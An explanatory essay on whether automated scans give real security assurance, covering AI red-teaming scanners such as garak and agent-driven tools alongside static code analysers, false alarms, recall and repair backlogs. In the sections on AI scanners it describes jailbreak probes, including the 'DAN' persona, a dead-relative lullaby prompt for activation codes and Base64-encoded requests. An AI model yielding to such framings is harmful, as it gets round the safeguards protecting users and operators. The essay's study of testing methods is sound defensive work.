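# Does automated AI safety scanning give real assurance or false confidence?

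## What does a push-button safety scan do, and what would count as assurance?

A scanner tests software or an AI system for known kinds of flaw, with little human work per run. Programmers have run scanners on ordinary code for decades. More recently, developers have built similar tools for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. These tools send a model up to thousands of hostile prompts, score the replies automatically, and report the results. Testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or misbehave is called red teaming, so a tool that automates this is called an AI red-teaming scanner.

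Automated scans are appealing because skilled red teamers are scarce, models change often, and a scan can run again after every change. But a scan that finds little or nothing is hard to interpret, because the system may have few or no flaws, or the scanner may have missed them.

### Scanners for ordinary code

A static analyser inspects source code without running it. Engineers call this static application security testing (SAST) when they do it for security. *Using Static Analysis to Find Bugs* (Ayewah, Pugh and colleagues, 2008) describes one static analyser, FindBugs, which looks for more than 300 kinds of mistake in Java programs. One is a function that does nothing except call itself, which makes the program run out of memory and crash. Experienced programmers make blatant mistakes like this, and a cheap tool can catch them. FindBugs found five of these functions in a single build of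 Sun's Java Development Kit, and Google found and fixed more than 70 in its own code.

The developers of FindBugs did not intend it to find every defect of a given kind or to prove that a program has none. For example, they left out many errors that occur only when a program takes one particular path, because the tool often cannot determine whether that path is possible and would produce too many false warnings. A program may therefore contain several such errors even if FindBugs reports none.

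A few static analysers aim to raise no false alarms and miss no flaws, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran a separate track for them when it compared analysers (NIST, 2023). That goal makes sense for code because a programming language has exact rules about what each statement does, but nobody has such rules for how a language model will answer an arbitrary sentence.

A web application scanner probes a running website from outside by sending it hostile input and examining the responses. NIST (2008) set out the minimum that such a tool should be able to do. Component checkers compare the outside libraries in a product with lists of known vulnerabilities. NIST includes all these kinds of scanning in the eleven techniques it recommends as a minimum for developers who verify their own software, along with others such as threat modelling (working out who might attack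 a system, and how) and tests built from past bugs. So even for ordinary code, the official advice treats scanning as one part of verification.

### One AI scan, from target to report

AI red-teaming scanners most resemble web application scanners. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, examined four AI scanners and found the same design in each. The user names a target, and a test suite runs pairs of components against it. In each pair, an attacker supplies prompts and a judge decides whether each attack succeeded. The scanner then lists the successful attacks in a report.

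One of the four, garak, is free, widely used and well documented. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024, *garak*) modelled it on Nmap, a tool that sends packets to the machines on a network and analyses the responses.

In garak, a component called a generator connects the scanner to the system being tested. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, that system can be anything from a bare model to a full application with filters and tools around it. A bank's chatbot has its own instructions, its own filters and perhaps access to customer records, so a scan of only the underlying model doesn't test the chatbot as a whole.

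**The attack prompts** come from what are now more than 190 probes, each designed to provoke one kind of failure. One probe prompts the model to play a dead relative who used to recite software activation codes as a lullaby. Another tests whether the model recommends software packages that don't exist, since a criminal could register an invented name and publish malware under it.

Many probes work through a fixed list of prompts. A fixed list makes a scan easy to repeat, but Derczynski and colleagues concede that it also makes an audit brittle and covers little of what a person could type. Once the prompts are public, developers can train models on them, which raises scores whether or not the models have become harder to attack in general.

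A second model can instead write the attacks during the conversation. For garak, Derczynski and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-2, on conversations that had ended in a failure such as toxic output. It reads the target's last reply and writes the next message to steer the conversation toward a similar failure. It drew toxic text from all seven models they tested, at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B. Microsoft's scanner PyRIT has a comparable mode, in which the judge also determines after every reply whether to continue.

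Before garak sends a prompt to the model, it can change the prompt's form with a buff, which might paraphrase it, translate it, or encode it in Base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. A model that refuses a request in plain English may comply with the same request in another form.

**The replies.** Language models give varying answers to the same prompt, so garak sends each one five times by default and records every reply.

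**The judge.** Garak calls its judges detectors, and the simplest ones search for words. A well-known family of attacks tells the model to become "DAN", a character who can "do anything now", and the matching detector searches the reply for strings such as "DAN" or "Developer Mode". The detector for invented software packages is more reliable because it can look the name up in the public registry. Most failures can't be checked this way, so garak uses trained classifiers for toxicity or misleading claims, and several other scanners ask a language model for a verdict. All of these methods make mistakes, and Brokman and colleagues found error rates of up to 37% in detecting successful attacks.

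**Aggregation.** The scanner then summarizes thousands of verdicts. For each pairing of probe and detector, garak prints a count such as 840/840, meaning that 840 of 840 replies seemed acceptable. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. From these results, garak computes grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). As garak's *Reporting* explains, one grade reflects the pass rate and another compares the target with a set of recently tested models. A target can therefore get a good relative grade even if every model in the comparison is weak.

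A user can also ask for a single score. The method in garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* takes the lower of the two grades for each pairing, then calculates a harmonic mean (an average that low values pull down sharply) within each of the two most important tiers of probes. It then averages the two tiers, counting the top one twice. Suppose a target has ten results in the top tier, nine graded 5 and one graded 1, and perfect grades in the tier below. The harmonic mean for the top tier is about 3.6, and the final score is 4.0 out of 5. A reader who sees only "4.0" can't tell that the target failed completely on one of the most important probes. The developers call relying on the score instead of the full results "a security risk - without exceptions".

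Each run of garak produces a complete log of prompts, replies and verdicts, a shorter log of the successful attacks, and a summary page. The complete log is the most useful for checking the work, because readers can see what the model wrote and disagree with the judge.

Running a scan used to require someone who could configure the tool. Newer products have an AI agent operate it. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a system from the security company Dreadnode in which the operator types a goal in plain language. The agent then picks the attacks, writes and runs the script, scores the replies and records the findings. In the paper's demonstration, the agent ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, pursuing 68 harmful or discriminatory goals, and the operator wrote no code. One model, Kimi K2, served as both attacker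 and judge.

The headline attack success rate is 85%. The same results list 401 full jailbreaks (cases where the model complied), 20 partial ones and 253 refusals, so the full jailbreak rate is 59.5%. The 85% matches the share of attacks (573) that produced a "finding" of any severity, including 152 of low severity. Either rate is a defensible summary, but a buyer comparing two products by attack success rate needs to know which one each vendor uses.

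With the easier interface, a scan still depends on its catalogue of attacks. The paper lists more than 45 attack strategies, and by November 2026 Dreadnode's *AI Red Teaming* listed more than 100. A clean result from the spring therefore came from a much smaller set of attacks than the same scan would run in the autumn.

### Errors, and the meaning of assurance

Suppose a system has ten real flaws and a scanner reports eight findings, six of which are real flaws. The other two findings are false positives, and the four flaws the scanner missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of findings that are real, here 6 out of 8, or 75%. Recall is the share of real flaws that the scanner finds, here 6 out of 10, or 60%.

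Precision depends on what counts as a real flaw. Ayewah and colleagues manually reviewed 379 FindBugs warnings about an official release of Java. Five came from faulty analysis, so precision was about 99% if all the others count as real flaws. But 160 of those others concerned code that could never run or that had little or no effect on what the program did. If they are excluded too, precision falls to about 56%.

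A user can work out the scanner's precision by checking each finding. Recall also depends on the flaws missing from the report, and a user who needs the scanner is unlikely to have a list of those.

An AI scanner can miss a flaw because its prompts fail to provoke it or because its judge fails to recognise it in the reply. If the prompts provoke 60% of the flaws in a system and the judge recognises 80% of those, the recall of the whole scan is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. The precision and recall figures described in garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* come from running detectors on replies that people or models had already labelled, so they measure only the judge. Only some detectors have these figures. For the rest, garak calculates the margin of error it prints beside an attack success rate as if the detector were perfect.

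Of the definitions of assurance collected in NIST's *Security Assurance*, the most useful here is "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim about security or privacy has been or will be achieved. The confidence needs grounds, so a correct guess doesn't qualify. A manager who trusts a worthless scan of a system that happens to be safe has false confidence, meaning a belief stronger than the evidence supports. The definition also requires a claim that states a property and the conditions under which it applies.

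For AI systems, the claim is often missing. Derczynski and colleagues argue that a model without a policy has no failure modes, because nobody has said what it must not do. A violent scene may be fine from a tool for novelists but unacceptable from a homework helper. Garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes a scheme, still experimental in July 2026, in which a user can record which behaviours a deployment permits and the scanner can first check what the model does when simply asked. If a model gives out activation codes on request, getting them with the lullaby prompt about a dead relative shows nothing about its defences.

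### Three things a clean report might mean

Someone who holds a clean report may take it to support any of three claims, and they differ enormously in strength.

*These tests found nothing.* The log is almost enough to support this claim. Strictly, it shows that the judge flagged none of the replies it could score. The distinction matters in practice because garak leaves unusable replies out of its totals, so a target that never gave a usable answer can appear as 0/0, with no failures. The claim also applies only to this run. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) points out that an attack success rate applies to one session and that a second session may not reproduce it.

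The claim that *this kind of flaw is rare* generalises from a sample, and statistics can help support it if the sample is sound. By a standard rule of thumb, n independent trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, or 0.36% for 840 clean replies. But at five replies per prompt, 840 replies come from only 168 prompts, and five answers to the same prompt are hardly independent. Counting prompts instead raises the bound to about 1.8%.

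Even that figure describes only prompts like the ones on the list. It would apply to real use if the list were a random sample of what users and attackers send, but nobody chooses probes that way. Srivastava and colleagues make the related point that probes unrelated to banking can give a misleading rate for a banking chatbot. Attackers don't sample at random either. Someone who finds the one wording in a thousand that works will keep using it, so the average then matters very little.

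People making decisions usually want to know that the system is safe. The strong definition in NIST's *System Assurance* requires justified confidence that a system works as intended and is free of exploitable vulnerabilities. No scan of prompts and replies comes close to that. Derczynski and colleagues, who built garak, write that the vulnerabilities of language models are an open class, that nobody can know the full set even for one model, and that garak therefore cannot give comprehensive answers. Garak also leaves aside problems in the surrounding system, such as weak access controls. Its *FAQ* answers "No" to the question of whether its results have scientific validity. Vendors can be less reserved. Dreadnode offers its exportable reports as a basis for "go/no-go decisions", but a decision to launch needs something much closer to the claim of safety than to a record of passed tests.

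### What a clean scan is worth

Between "the tests found nothing" and "the system is safe" there is room for a more modest question: how much should a clean scan lower someone's estimate that a particular flaw is present? Probability theory gives an exact answer, given three inputs. Let p be the chance, before the scan, that the system has the flaw. Let r be the recall, here the chance that the scan reports the flaw if it is there. Let f be the false alarm rate, the chance that the scan reports the flaw if it is absent. Then:

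P(flaw given a clean scan) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

To illustrate the formula, suppose 300 of 1,000 systems have the flaw (p = 0.3) and the scanner has a false alarm rate of 10% (f = 0.1). Of the 700 systems without the flaw, 630 get a clean report. If recall is 0.5, the scanner also gives clean reports to 150 of the 300 flawed systems. That makes 780 clean reports, 150 of them wrong, so the chance of a flaw after a clean scan is about 19%. If recall is 0.9, the scanner misses only 30 flawed systems, and the chance falls to 30 out of 660, or about 4.5%.

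The starting estimate matters just as much. The table keeps the false alarm rate at 10% and adds a case where the flaw is very likely from the start, as it may be for a broad question like "can anyone get this model to break its rules?"

| Recall of the scan | Chance of a flaw after a clean scan, if it was 30% before | Chance of a flaw after a clean scan, if it was 90% before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30% | 90% |
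| 0.5 | 19% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 50% |

In the top row, recall equals the false alarm rate. The scanner reports a flaw as often in sound systems as in flawed ones, so a clean report carries no information, however many prompts the scanner sent. In the right-hand column, even a clean report from an excellent scanner leaves about a 50% chance that the system is flawed.

False alarms, which annoy users most, have little effect on what a clean report is worth. If the scanner in the first example never raised one, the 19% chance of a flaw after a clean report would fall only to about 18%. The value of a clean report depends almost entirely on recall, which users of AI scanners generally don't know. Someone who starts at 30% and knows nothing about recall can conclude only that the chance of a flaw is now between zero and 32%. The upper end is above 30% because a scanner that catches nothing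 and still raises false alarms passes every flawed system but flags some sound ones.

One way to estimate recall is to plant known flaws and count how many the scanner finds. When NIST tried this with static analysers, the tools found planted bugs at a different rate from bugs already in the code, so a score on one was a poor guide to the other. That result covers only code, but a weakness deliberately trained into a language model might also be easier or harder for a scanner to find than one that arises in ordinary training. NIST advised buyers of static analysers to try the tools on their own code before relying on them. For an AI scanner, the nearest equivalent would be to run it on a system whose failures skilled people have already found by hand and count how many it reports.

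## Why are so many scanner warnings ignored or left unfixed?

False alarms can make a scanner's findings useless, though they barely change how much assurance a clean report gives. Most code is sound, so a scanner has far more chances to raise a false alarm than to catch a flaw. Suppose a static analyser checks 10,000 pieces of code, 100 of which have a real flaw. With 80% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, it reports 80 of the flaws but also flags 495 of the 9,900 sound pieces. Only about 14% of the 575 findings the developer gets are real.

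If p is the share of checks that concern a real flaw, r is recall and f is the false alarm rate, then:

precision = pr / [pr + (1 − p)f]

The table applies this to the same tool on code with more flaws.

| Share of checks that concern a real flaw | Real findings | False findings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |

A vendor can therefore report high precision on a test full of planted flaws, while a customer with fairly clean code can get mostly false alarms from the same product. For nine in ten findings to be real in the top row, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

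A developer who spends ten minutes on each finding in that row works for about 72 minutes per real flaw. After many false or unimportant warnings, many people start skimming. This decline in attention is called alert fatigue. Skimming can be reasonable, because a minor flaw may not be worth 72 minutes of work. But a developer who stops reading the findings also misses all 80 real flaws, one of which may be serious.

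Christakis and Bird (2016), in *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, asked developers at Microsoft how many false positives they would accept. Ninety percent would accept a tool if 5% of its findings were false, 47% would accept 15%, and only 24% would accept 20%. These are shares of the findings, whereas the 5% in the example is a share of the checks on sound code. Of the example tool's findings, 86% are false, far more than most of these developers would accept.

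### What developers complain about

Christakis and Bird sent a survey to 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers and got 375 replies. The top complaint was that analysers come with the wrong checks switched on, such as rules about naming variables or spelling in comments. Warnings from these checks can be accurate but still unwelcome. Bad warning messages came second and false positives third, followed by slow tools and a lack of suggested fixes.

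Missed flaws came near the bottom of the list. Yet the developers surveyed split almost evenly when they had to choose: 50.7% would accept more false alarms to catch more real flaws, and 49.3% preferred the reverse. Perhaps developers want scanners to catch more flaws but rarely notice the missed ones, which, unlike false alarms, don't interrupt their work.

For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers for 40 to 60 minutes each and had most of them use a static analyser while thinking aloud. Sixteen worked at one large company, and four were graduate students with industry experience. All 20 thought such tools were worth using, but 19 had trouble understanding the results, 17 had trouble adjusting the tool to their needs, and 15 complained about how it fitted into their work. Fourteen complained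 about the output, including its false positives and volume, and one developer described a long list of FindBugs warnings as "a bunch of junk to sift through".

Several developers wanted a better way to set a finding aside. Of the Microsoft developers, 46% used some form of suppression, which means marking a finding so that it no longer appears. But one of Johnson and colleagues' interviewees worried about turning a warning off and forgetting to turn it back on. Another wanted to record judgements that an ordinary "ignore" button doesn't capture, for instance that a warning didn't matter now but would if certain conditions changed.

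Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold (2024) reviewed the research literature in a workshop paper, *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools*, the broadest of the three studies. They screened 230 papers from two databases and kept 89 that dealt with the actual use of security analysers. More than two thirds of the 89 reported false positives as a problem, nearly twice as many as reported the next most common problem, poorly presented output. Fewer reported time-consuming setup, the manual effort of fixing or disrupted work.

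That count measures how often researchers mention a problem, not how much it hinders developers. Anyone who has built a tool to reduce false positives will naturally mention them in the paper's introduction. When Christakis and Bird asked developers directly, false positives came third, and in the interviews more people struggled to understand findings than complained about the output. The three studies show that people say they ignore noisy tools, but none followed the same developers over time, so they can't show how quickly attention declines or how many false alarms it takes.

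### True findings that go nowhere

Engineers would leave many warnings unfixed even if a scanner raised no false alarms. In May 2009, hundreds of Google engineers took part in a week devoted to FindBugs warnings. They reviewed 3,954 warnings, filed bug reports for 1,746 (44%) and fixed 640 (16%), according to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018). *The Google FindBugs fixit* (Ayewah and Pugh, 2010) reports that the engineers flagged most of the issues for fixing, but that few seemed to be causing serious problems in production.

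Warnings are ignored partly because of when they arrive. By the time code is running, tests, reviewers and users have already exposed many of the harmful mistakes, so the ones a scanner finds are more likely to be harmless. Fixing them also carries some risk of breaking working code. Google surveyed developers who had encountered the same kinds of issue at different stages. They considered 74% of the issues flagged during compilation (when a tool turns source code into a runnable program) to be real problems, compared with 21% of those found in code already in the shared codebase.

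**Unclear messages** can make a correct finding look false. In 2014 Google added a check for calls that passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function. About once a week, a developer reported that the check was wrong, but it was right every time. The function accepted only one kind of placeholder, and the developers had used others. The reports stopped after the team added that fact to the warning.

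Google counts a finding as an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no positive action after seeing it, whether or not the flaw is real. This measure predicts whether people will keep using a tool, but it is a poor guide to the tool's accuracy, because a warning about a serious flaw counts against the scanner if nobody understands it, and a mistaken warning doesn't count if it prompts someone to tidy the code.

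When a warning comes with **no suggested fix**, the developer has to work one out. One developer interviewed by Johnson and colleagues argued that if a tool can identify an error, "you should be able to tell me how to fix it". Others were wary of automatic repairs because they had seen them go wrong or wanted to know that the program would still behave as before. *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (Wadhams, 2024) cites an evaluation of 46 analysers in which Nachtigall and colleagues found that more than three quarters gave poor fix suggestions and more than half gave warnings with too little detail.

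Buyers can't easily learn which scanners are better. *Why Can't Johnny Fix Vulnerabilities* (Smith, Nguyen Quang Do and Murphy-Hill, 2020) found that commercial licences often forbid customers to publish evaluations, and it quotes a licence from Coverity, a well-known analyser, that bars disclosing comparisons with other products. The paper also describes a study by Imtiaz and colleagues of how developers handled Coverity's warnings. The warnings were mostly simple, yet developers took disproportionately long to fix them, so the difficulty of the repairs can't have been the main obstacle.

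Better scanning technology may help least with warnings that have **no owner**. A security team can find a flaw, but it usually needs someone else to fix it. The person who wrote the faulty code may have left, and whoever maintains it now may have other priorities. In meetings about service failures at Microsoft, Christakis and Bird heard remarks such as "if developers don't feel pain, they often don't care". Of the Microsoft developers who had stopped using static analysis, 24% stopped because their team no longer required it.

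### How long findings stay open

The largest datasets on repair come from companies that sell security testing, and a big backlog is good for their business. Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026), based on the code-scanning company's own scans, reports that half of all flaws are still open after 243 days. About 42% stay open for more than a year, and 10% for more than five. The analysis covers 1.6 million applications and 141.3 million raw findings, according to Cyentia Institute's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026). Since these are raw findings, some of the oldest "flaws" may be false alarms that nobody closed.

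The half-life had fallen slightly, from 252 days a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of organisations with flaws more than a year old rose from 74% to 82%. Both can happen at once because a backlog depends on how many new flaws are found as well as how many are fixed. Veracode estimates that a typical organisation fixes around 10% of its flaws each month. If it has 1,000 open flaws, it fixes about 100 that month, so the backlog grows if scanners report more than 100 new ones. Buying another scanner therefore makes the backlog longer unless someone also pays for more repair work.

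Flaws in outside libraries last longer, and half are still open after 358 days. A product may use a library that depends on a second library, and replacing the second can break the first. Library flaws make up only 9% of all flaws open for more than a year, but 66% of those Veracode rates as both severe and easy to exploit.

False alarms can't explain why organisations are slow to fix vulnerabilities that attackers are already using. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists these vulnerabilities, and the telecoms company Verizon tracks how organisations deal with them in its yearly data breach report. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* reports that in the 2026 results, about 13,000 organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the listed vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43.

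*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) explains that Qualys, which sells vulnerability scanning, contributed an analysis of more than a billion repair records to the Verizon report. These figures mostly concern installing other companies' patches, which is different from fixing one's own code. They are still informative because the flaws are real and dangerous, and a tool has already detected them.

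There is a little direct evidence about AI systems. Cobalt sells penetration tests, in which people try to break into a system with the owner's permission. Its *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* reports that customers fixed only 38% of the high-risk flaws found in applications built on language models, the lowest rate for any type of application. Human testers found these flaws, so scanner noise probably doesn't explain the low rate. The rate may be low partly because a company that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model often can't repair the model and can only add instructions and filters around it.

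Managers may not know how slow repairs are. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), made with Cobalt, surveyed 450 security leaders and practitioners. Among top executives, 57% said their organisation consistently met its deadlines for fixing flaws, compared with 15% of practitioners.

### Warnings that developers act on

Some companies have got developers to fix very large numbers of scanner findings. Google is one of them, but its first three attempts failed. In 2006 it ran FindBugs on its whole Java codebase every night and put the results on a dashboard, which few engineers visited. Next, a small team sorted the findings by hand and filed bug reports, including during the week in 2009, but this took too much labour to sustain. The team then posted findings as comments during code review, when a colleague checks a proposed change before it joins the shared codebase.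 This also failed, because effective false positives made developers lose confidence and personal settings meant that two people working on the same code could see different findings.

Google's later approach sorts checks by reliability. If a check produces no effective false positives and has an easy fix, the tool's developers first repair every existing case in the codebase. They then make the check a compiler error, so that code with the flaw won't build. They chose errors because Google's developers had ignored compiler warnings. Of the developers who received a repair, 57% were happy about it, 41% were neutral and 2% objected.

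Checks that don't meet this standard go to Tricorder, Google's platform for showing findings during code review. A check qualifies only if fewer than 10% of its findings are effective false positives. Reviewers can click "Please fix" on a finding, and code authors can often apply a ready-made repair. Anyone involved can click "Not useful", which sends a bug report to the team responsible for the check. If the "Not useful" clicks for a tool exceed 10%, the Tricorder team switches it off until its developers improve it.

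In January 2018, Tricorder was analysing about 50,000 proposed changes a day. Reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, and "Not useful" was clicked 250 times a day. About 5% of the clicks were therefore negative, though nobody knows what people who clicked neither button thought. The buttons also work because reviewers, by convention, usually withhold approval until the author has dealt with every comment, so each finding has an owner and a deadline.

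Facebook came closer to isolating the effect of timing. Its analyser Infer looks for errors such as crashes and memory faults in mobile apps and server code. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019), by the company's own engineers, describes how they first ran Infer nightly on the whole Android app and assigned 20 to 30 of the resulting issues to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. Almost none of those developers acted, although the engineers believed that fewer than 20% of the findings were false. They then had Infer comment on each change during code review, and the fix rate rose to over 70%, even though the analysis and its false positive rate were the same. In an earlier post, Facebook had put the fix rate during code review at around 80%.

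Facebook's developers gave two reasons why warnings are easier to act on during code review. They already have the code in mind, whereas a report about something else makes them set aside their current problem and recall the details of another. A comment on a new change also usually reaches the person who introduced the flaw.

Twenty or thirty issues is a small sample for this comparison, and nobody assigned findings to the two methods at random. The nightly list also covered old code, while the comments covered new mistakes, so the jump from near zero to 70% reflects timing, ownership and the age of the code together. Google's failed attempt shows that moving findings into code review isn't enough if developers distrust them. Even so, an effect this large from the same analysis is hard to dismiss, and Facebook's developers had resolved over 100,000 Infer issues by the time of the account.

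Long lists of warnings can be useful if someone is assigned to review them. Facebook's security analyser, Zoncolan, traces untrusted data through more than 100 million lines of server code. Security engineers filter its full results on a dashboard and send confirmed flaws, with advice, to the product teams. Only the more reliable checks comment directly on a developer's change, while an on-call engineer reviews the less certain findings. People acted on close to 80% of Zoncolan's findings. In six months, it caught 211 severe issues in proposed changes and another 122 in existing code, so checking only proposed changes would have missed more than a third of them.

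Google and Facebook took different approaches to getting warnings attention. Google mostly runs simple checks and leaves out analyses that trace a problem across a whole program, partly because reducing their false alarms would take so much work. This keeps developers' trust but misses some flaws. Facebook wanted to catch flaws that span many parts of a program, so it built more elaborate tools and paid specialists to handle the uncertain results.

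Both accounts concern code, so any lesson for AI red-teaming scanners is an inference. A scan of a finished chatbot is more like Infer's nightly list than like a comment on a new code change. It reports behaviour that may have no identifiable author, often to people who didn't build the model. If the pattern carries over, assigning each finding to a named person will matter much more than improving the charts.

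### Using a language model to sort the findings

A newer idea is to let a language model discard false alarms before a person sees them. In *QASecClaw*, Ameen, Alam and Islam (2026) built a system that first runs Semgrep, a widely used static analyser. A language model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, then reads each finding alongside the source code and decides whether to keep it. For example, Semgrep may flag any user input that reaches a database query, and the model can discard the finding if an earlier line has already made the input safe. If the model fails to give a usable answer, the system keeps the findings. The model doesn't look for new flaws, so the system can't find any that Semgrep misses.

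They tested it on the OWASP Benchmark, a public set of 2,740 small Java programs made for comparing security tools. False positives fell from 560 to 64, and precision rose from 69.5% to 95.1%. Recall fell from 90.0% to 87.1% because the model also threw out 40 real flaws that Semgrep had found. The model removed about 12 false alarms for every real flaw it threw out, which many teams would accept.

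The losses were very uneven, though. The benchmark's tables imply that 33 of the 40 were trust boundary violations, where a program mixes data from users with data it treats as reliable. The paper's text gives 48, but that exceeds the total loss. Recall in that category fell from 82% to 42%. Ameen and colleagues suggest that such flaws depend on an application's design and security policy, which aren't always visible in the code. A team that cared about that kind of flaw would miss this change if it looked only at the average drop of three percentage points.

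The benchmark also differs from ordinary code in ways that affect the headline figure. Its programs are synthetic and self-contained, while a real flaw may depend on several files, a configuration setting and an outside framework. The correct answers are public, so the model may have seen them in training. Real flaws are present in 52% of the programs. If only 1% had them, the same recall and false alarm rate would give a precision of about 15% instead of 95%. Semgrep alone would have a precision of about 2%, so the filter would still help a lot. Precision on real code could well be higher than 15%, because the benchmark's sound programs imitate flawed ones and most real code doesn't.

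People's corrections could improve such a filter over time. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (Wienczkowski, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of automated security testing and found no system that refines its analysis using engineers' decisions about which findings are real. Google and Facebook rely on people to do this, sending complaints about a check to whoever maintains it.

QASecClaw lists the findings it suppresses, so a team can inspect a random sample of them. In the benchmark, the model discarded 536 findings, of which 40 were real, so a sample of 50 would contain about four real flaws. In code where only 1% of cases are flawed, the same error rates would put fewer than one real flaw among every thousand discarded findings. A sample of 50 would then almost certainly contain no real flaws, even if the filter was still discarding about half the trust boundary violations that Semgrep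 found.

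## How much does a clean code scan prove, and how much do people think it proves?

The value of a clean report depends mostly on how many flaws the scanner missed, and unlike the ignored warnings in a backlog, those flaws aren't on any list. For ordinary code, researchers can estimate that number. Public databases describe many thousands of vulnerabilities in real programs, often with a link to the fix. A researcher can run a scanner on a version of a program that still has one of these flaws and see whether the scanner reports it.

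### How many known flaws scanners find

Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, ran six static analysers on 27 open-source C or C++ programs with a total of 1.15 million lines of code and 192 known vulnerabilities. Five of the analysers were free, and the sixth was a commercial product that the researchers did not name.

It is hard to tell whether an analyser has found a particular flaw. For example, a program may miscalculate the size of a piece of text on line 3 and then write past the end of its memory on line 18. Analysers tend to mark line 18, where the damage happens, while the public record of the vulnerability may mention only the mistake on line 3. Lipp and colleagues therefore checked whether the analyser had marked the right function (a named block of code) and used four criteria for success.

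| What counts as finding a flaw | Missed by the best single analyser | Missed by the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Any warning in at least one affected function | 47% | 30% |
| A warning of the right class in at least one affected function | 70% | 57% |
| Any warning in every affected function | 64% | 43% |
| A warning of the right class in every affected function | 80% | 69% |

The commercial product did best on every criterion but missed nearly half the flaws even on the most lenient one. Adding four more analysers raised the share found by that criterion to 70%, but the combination also marked an extra 15% of all functions as suspect. Judging from the paper's comparisons, it marked very roughly 30% of functions in total. A tool that marked 30% of functions at random would be credited with finding about 30% of the flaws, so the 70% is less impressive than it looks.

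Tests on artificial examples had given much higher figures. Infer, Facebook's analyser, had found 79% of the planted bugs in a widely used set of small programs. But it was among the three weakest analysers on the real vulnerabilities, although Lipp and colleagues had to use a version from 2018.

*An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2024) examined code review, the stage at which Google and Facebook had most success in getting warnings fixed. The researchers ran five free analysers on 815 changes to C and C++ programs. Each change had contributed to a vulnerability discovered later. The best analyser, Flawfinder, put a warning in at least one flawed function in 52% of the changes. The researchers could identify which functions were flawed in 697 of the changes, and in 156 of these (22%) none of the five analysers marked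 a flawed function.

These figures also overstate how much the analysers catch, because at least 76% of the warnings in flawed functions were unrelated to the vulnerability. But a vulnerability often builds up over several changes, which gives the analysers more than one chance to catch it. The researchers found that only about 10% of the vulnerabilities got no warning.

A warning in the right place about the wrong problem may not help anyone. In *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools*, Hassler, Görz and Lipp (2025) measured how much such coincidences inflate the results. They tested five static analysers and 13 fuzzers on 112 known flaws in seven programs. A fuzzer runs a program repeatedly on generated inputs and checks for signs of failure. They ran each fuzzer ten times, for 48 hours each time.

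The researchers first matched warnings to flaws automatically, by function and type of flaw. By this count, the static analysers found 40 flaws and the fuzzers found 43. Only ten flaws were found by both kinds of tool, and 39 were found by neither.

Two researchers then spent about 20 hours each reading the 424 analyser warnings in the relevant functions. They judged that only 35 described the flaw closely enough for a code reviewer to recognise it. By that standard, the five analysers together had found 12 of the 112 flaws, a recall of 11%, and the best of them, CodeQL, had found eight. Even if none of those 12 was among the 43 that the fuzzers found, at least 57 flaws escaped all 18 tools.

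The correction probably applies to the 2022 results too, because 111 of that study's 192 flaws came from the same collection and the researchers used similar automatic rules to match them to warnings. The analysers' true recall on such flaws may therefore be well below even the strict figures in the table.

The clean-scan formula was applied earlier with a 30% chance of a flaw before the scan and a 10% false alarm rate. Under the same assumptions, a clean scan lowers the chance of a flaw to 18% if the scanner's recall is 53%, but only to just under 30% if its recall is 11%.

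Hassler and colleagues switched on every check relevant to security, and the analysers produced about 44,000 warnings on these seven programs, so nobody would get a clean report with those settings. A team that gets a clean report on a large program has probably switched off some checks or suppressed some findings. Either can lower recall further, so the measured figures may be too high for the scans that people rely on.

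The measured detection rates could also be too low if developers had already been running analysers. They would have removed the easy flaws before anyone could add them to a database, leaving mostly hard ones in the tests. Hassler and colleagues suspect that these projects weren't using static analysers, because so many warnings were outstanding. But the selection effect matters to any team that scans regularly. Once developers have fixed everything a scanner reports, the flaws left in the old code are ones it can't detect, so another clean report from the same scanner adds almost no evidence that the old code is safe.

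### Where scanners do well, and how rarely anyone reports recall

Recall can be much higher for a single, well-understood kind of flaw. *Where Do Smart Contract Security Analyzers Fall Short?* (Abdelaziz, Alsaghir and Ali, 2026) tested six analysers on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. In one classic flaw, called reentrancy, a contract pays a user before recording the payment, so the user can interrupt and withdraw the same money again. Of 95 contracts with this flaw, the analyser Slither missed one, and three others missed two or three each. By the same formula, a clean result from Slither would cut a 30% chance of reentrancy to about half a percent.

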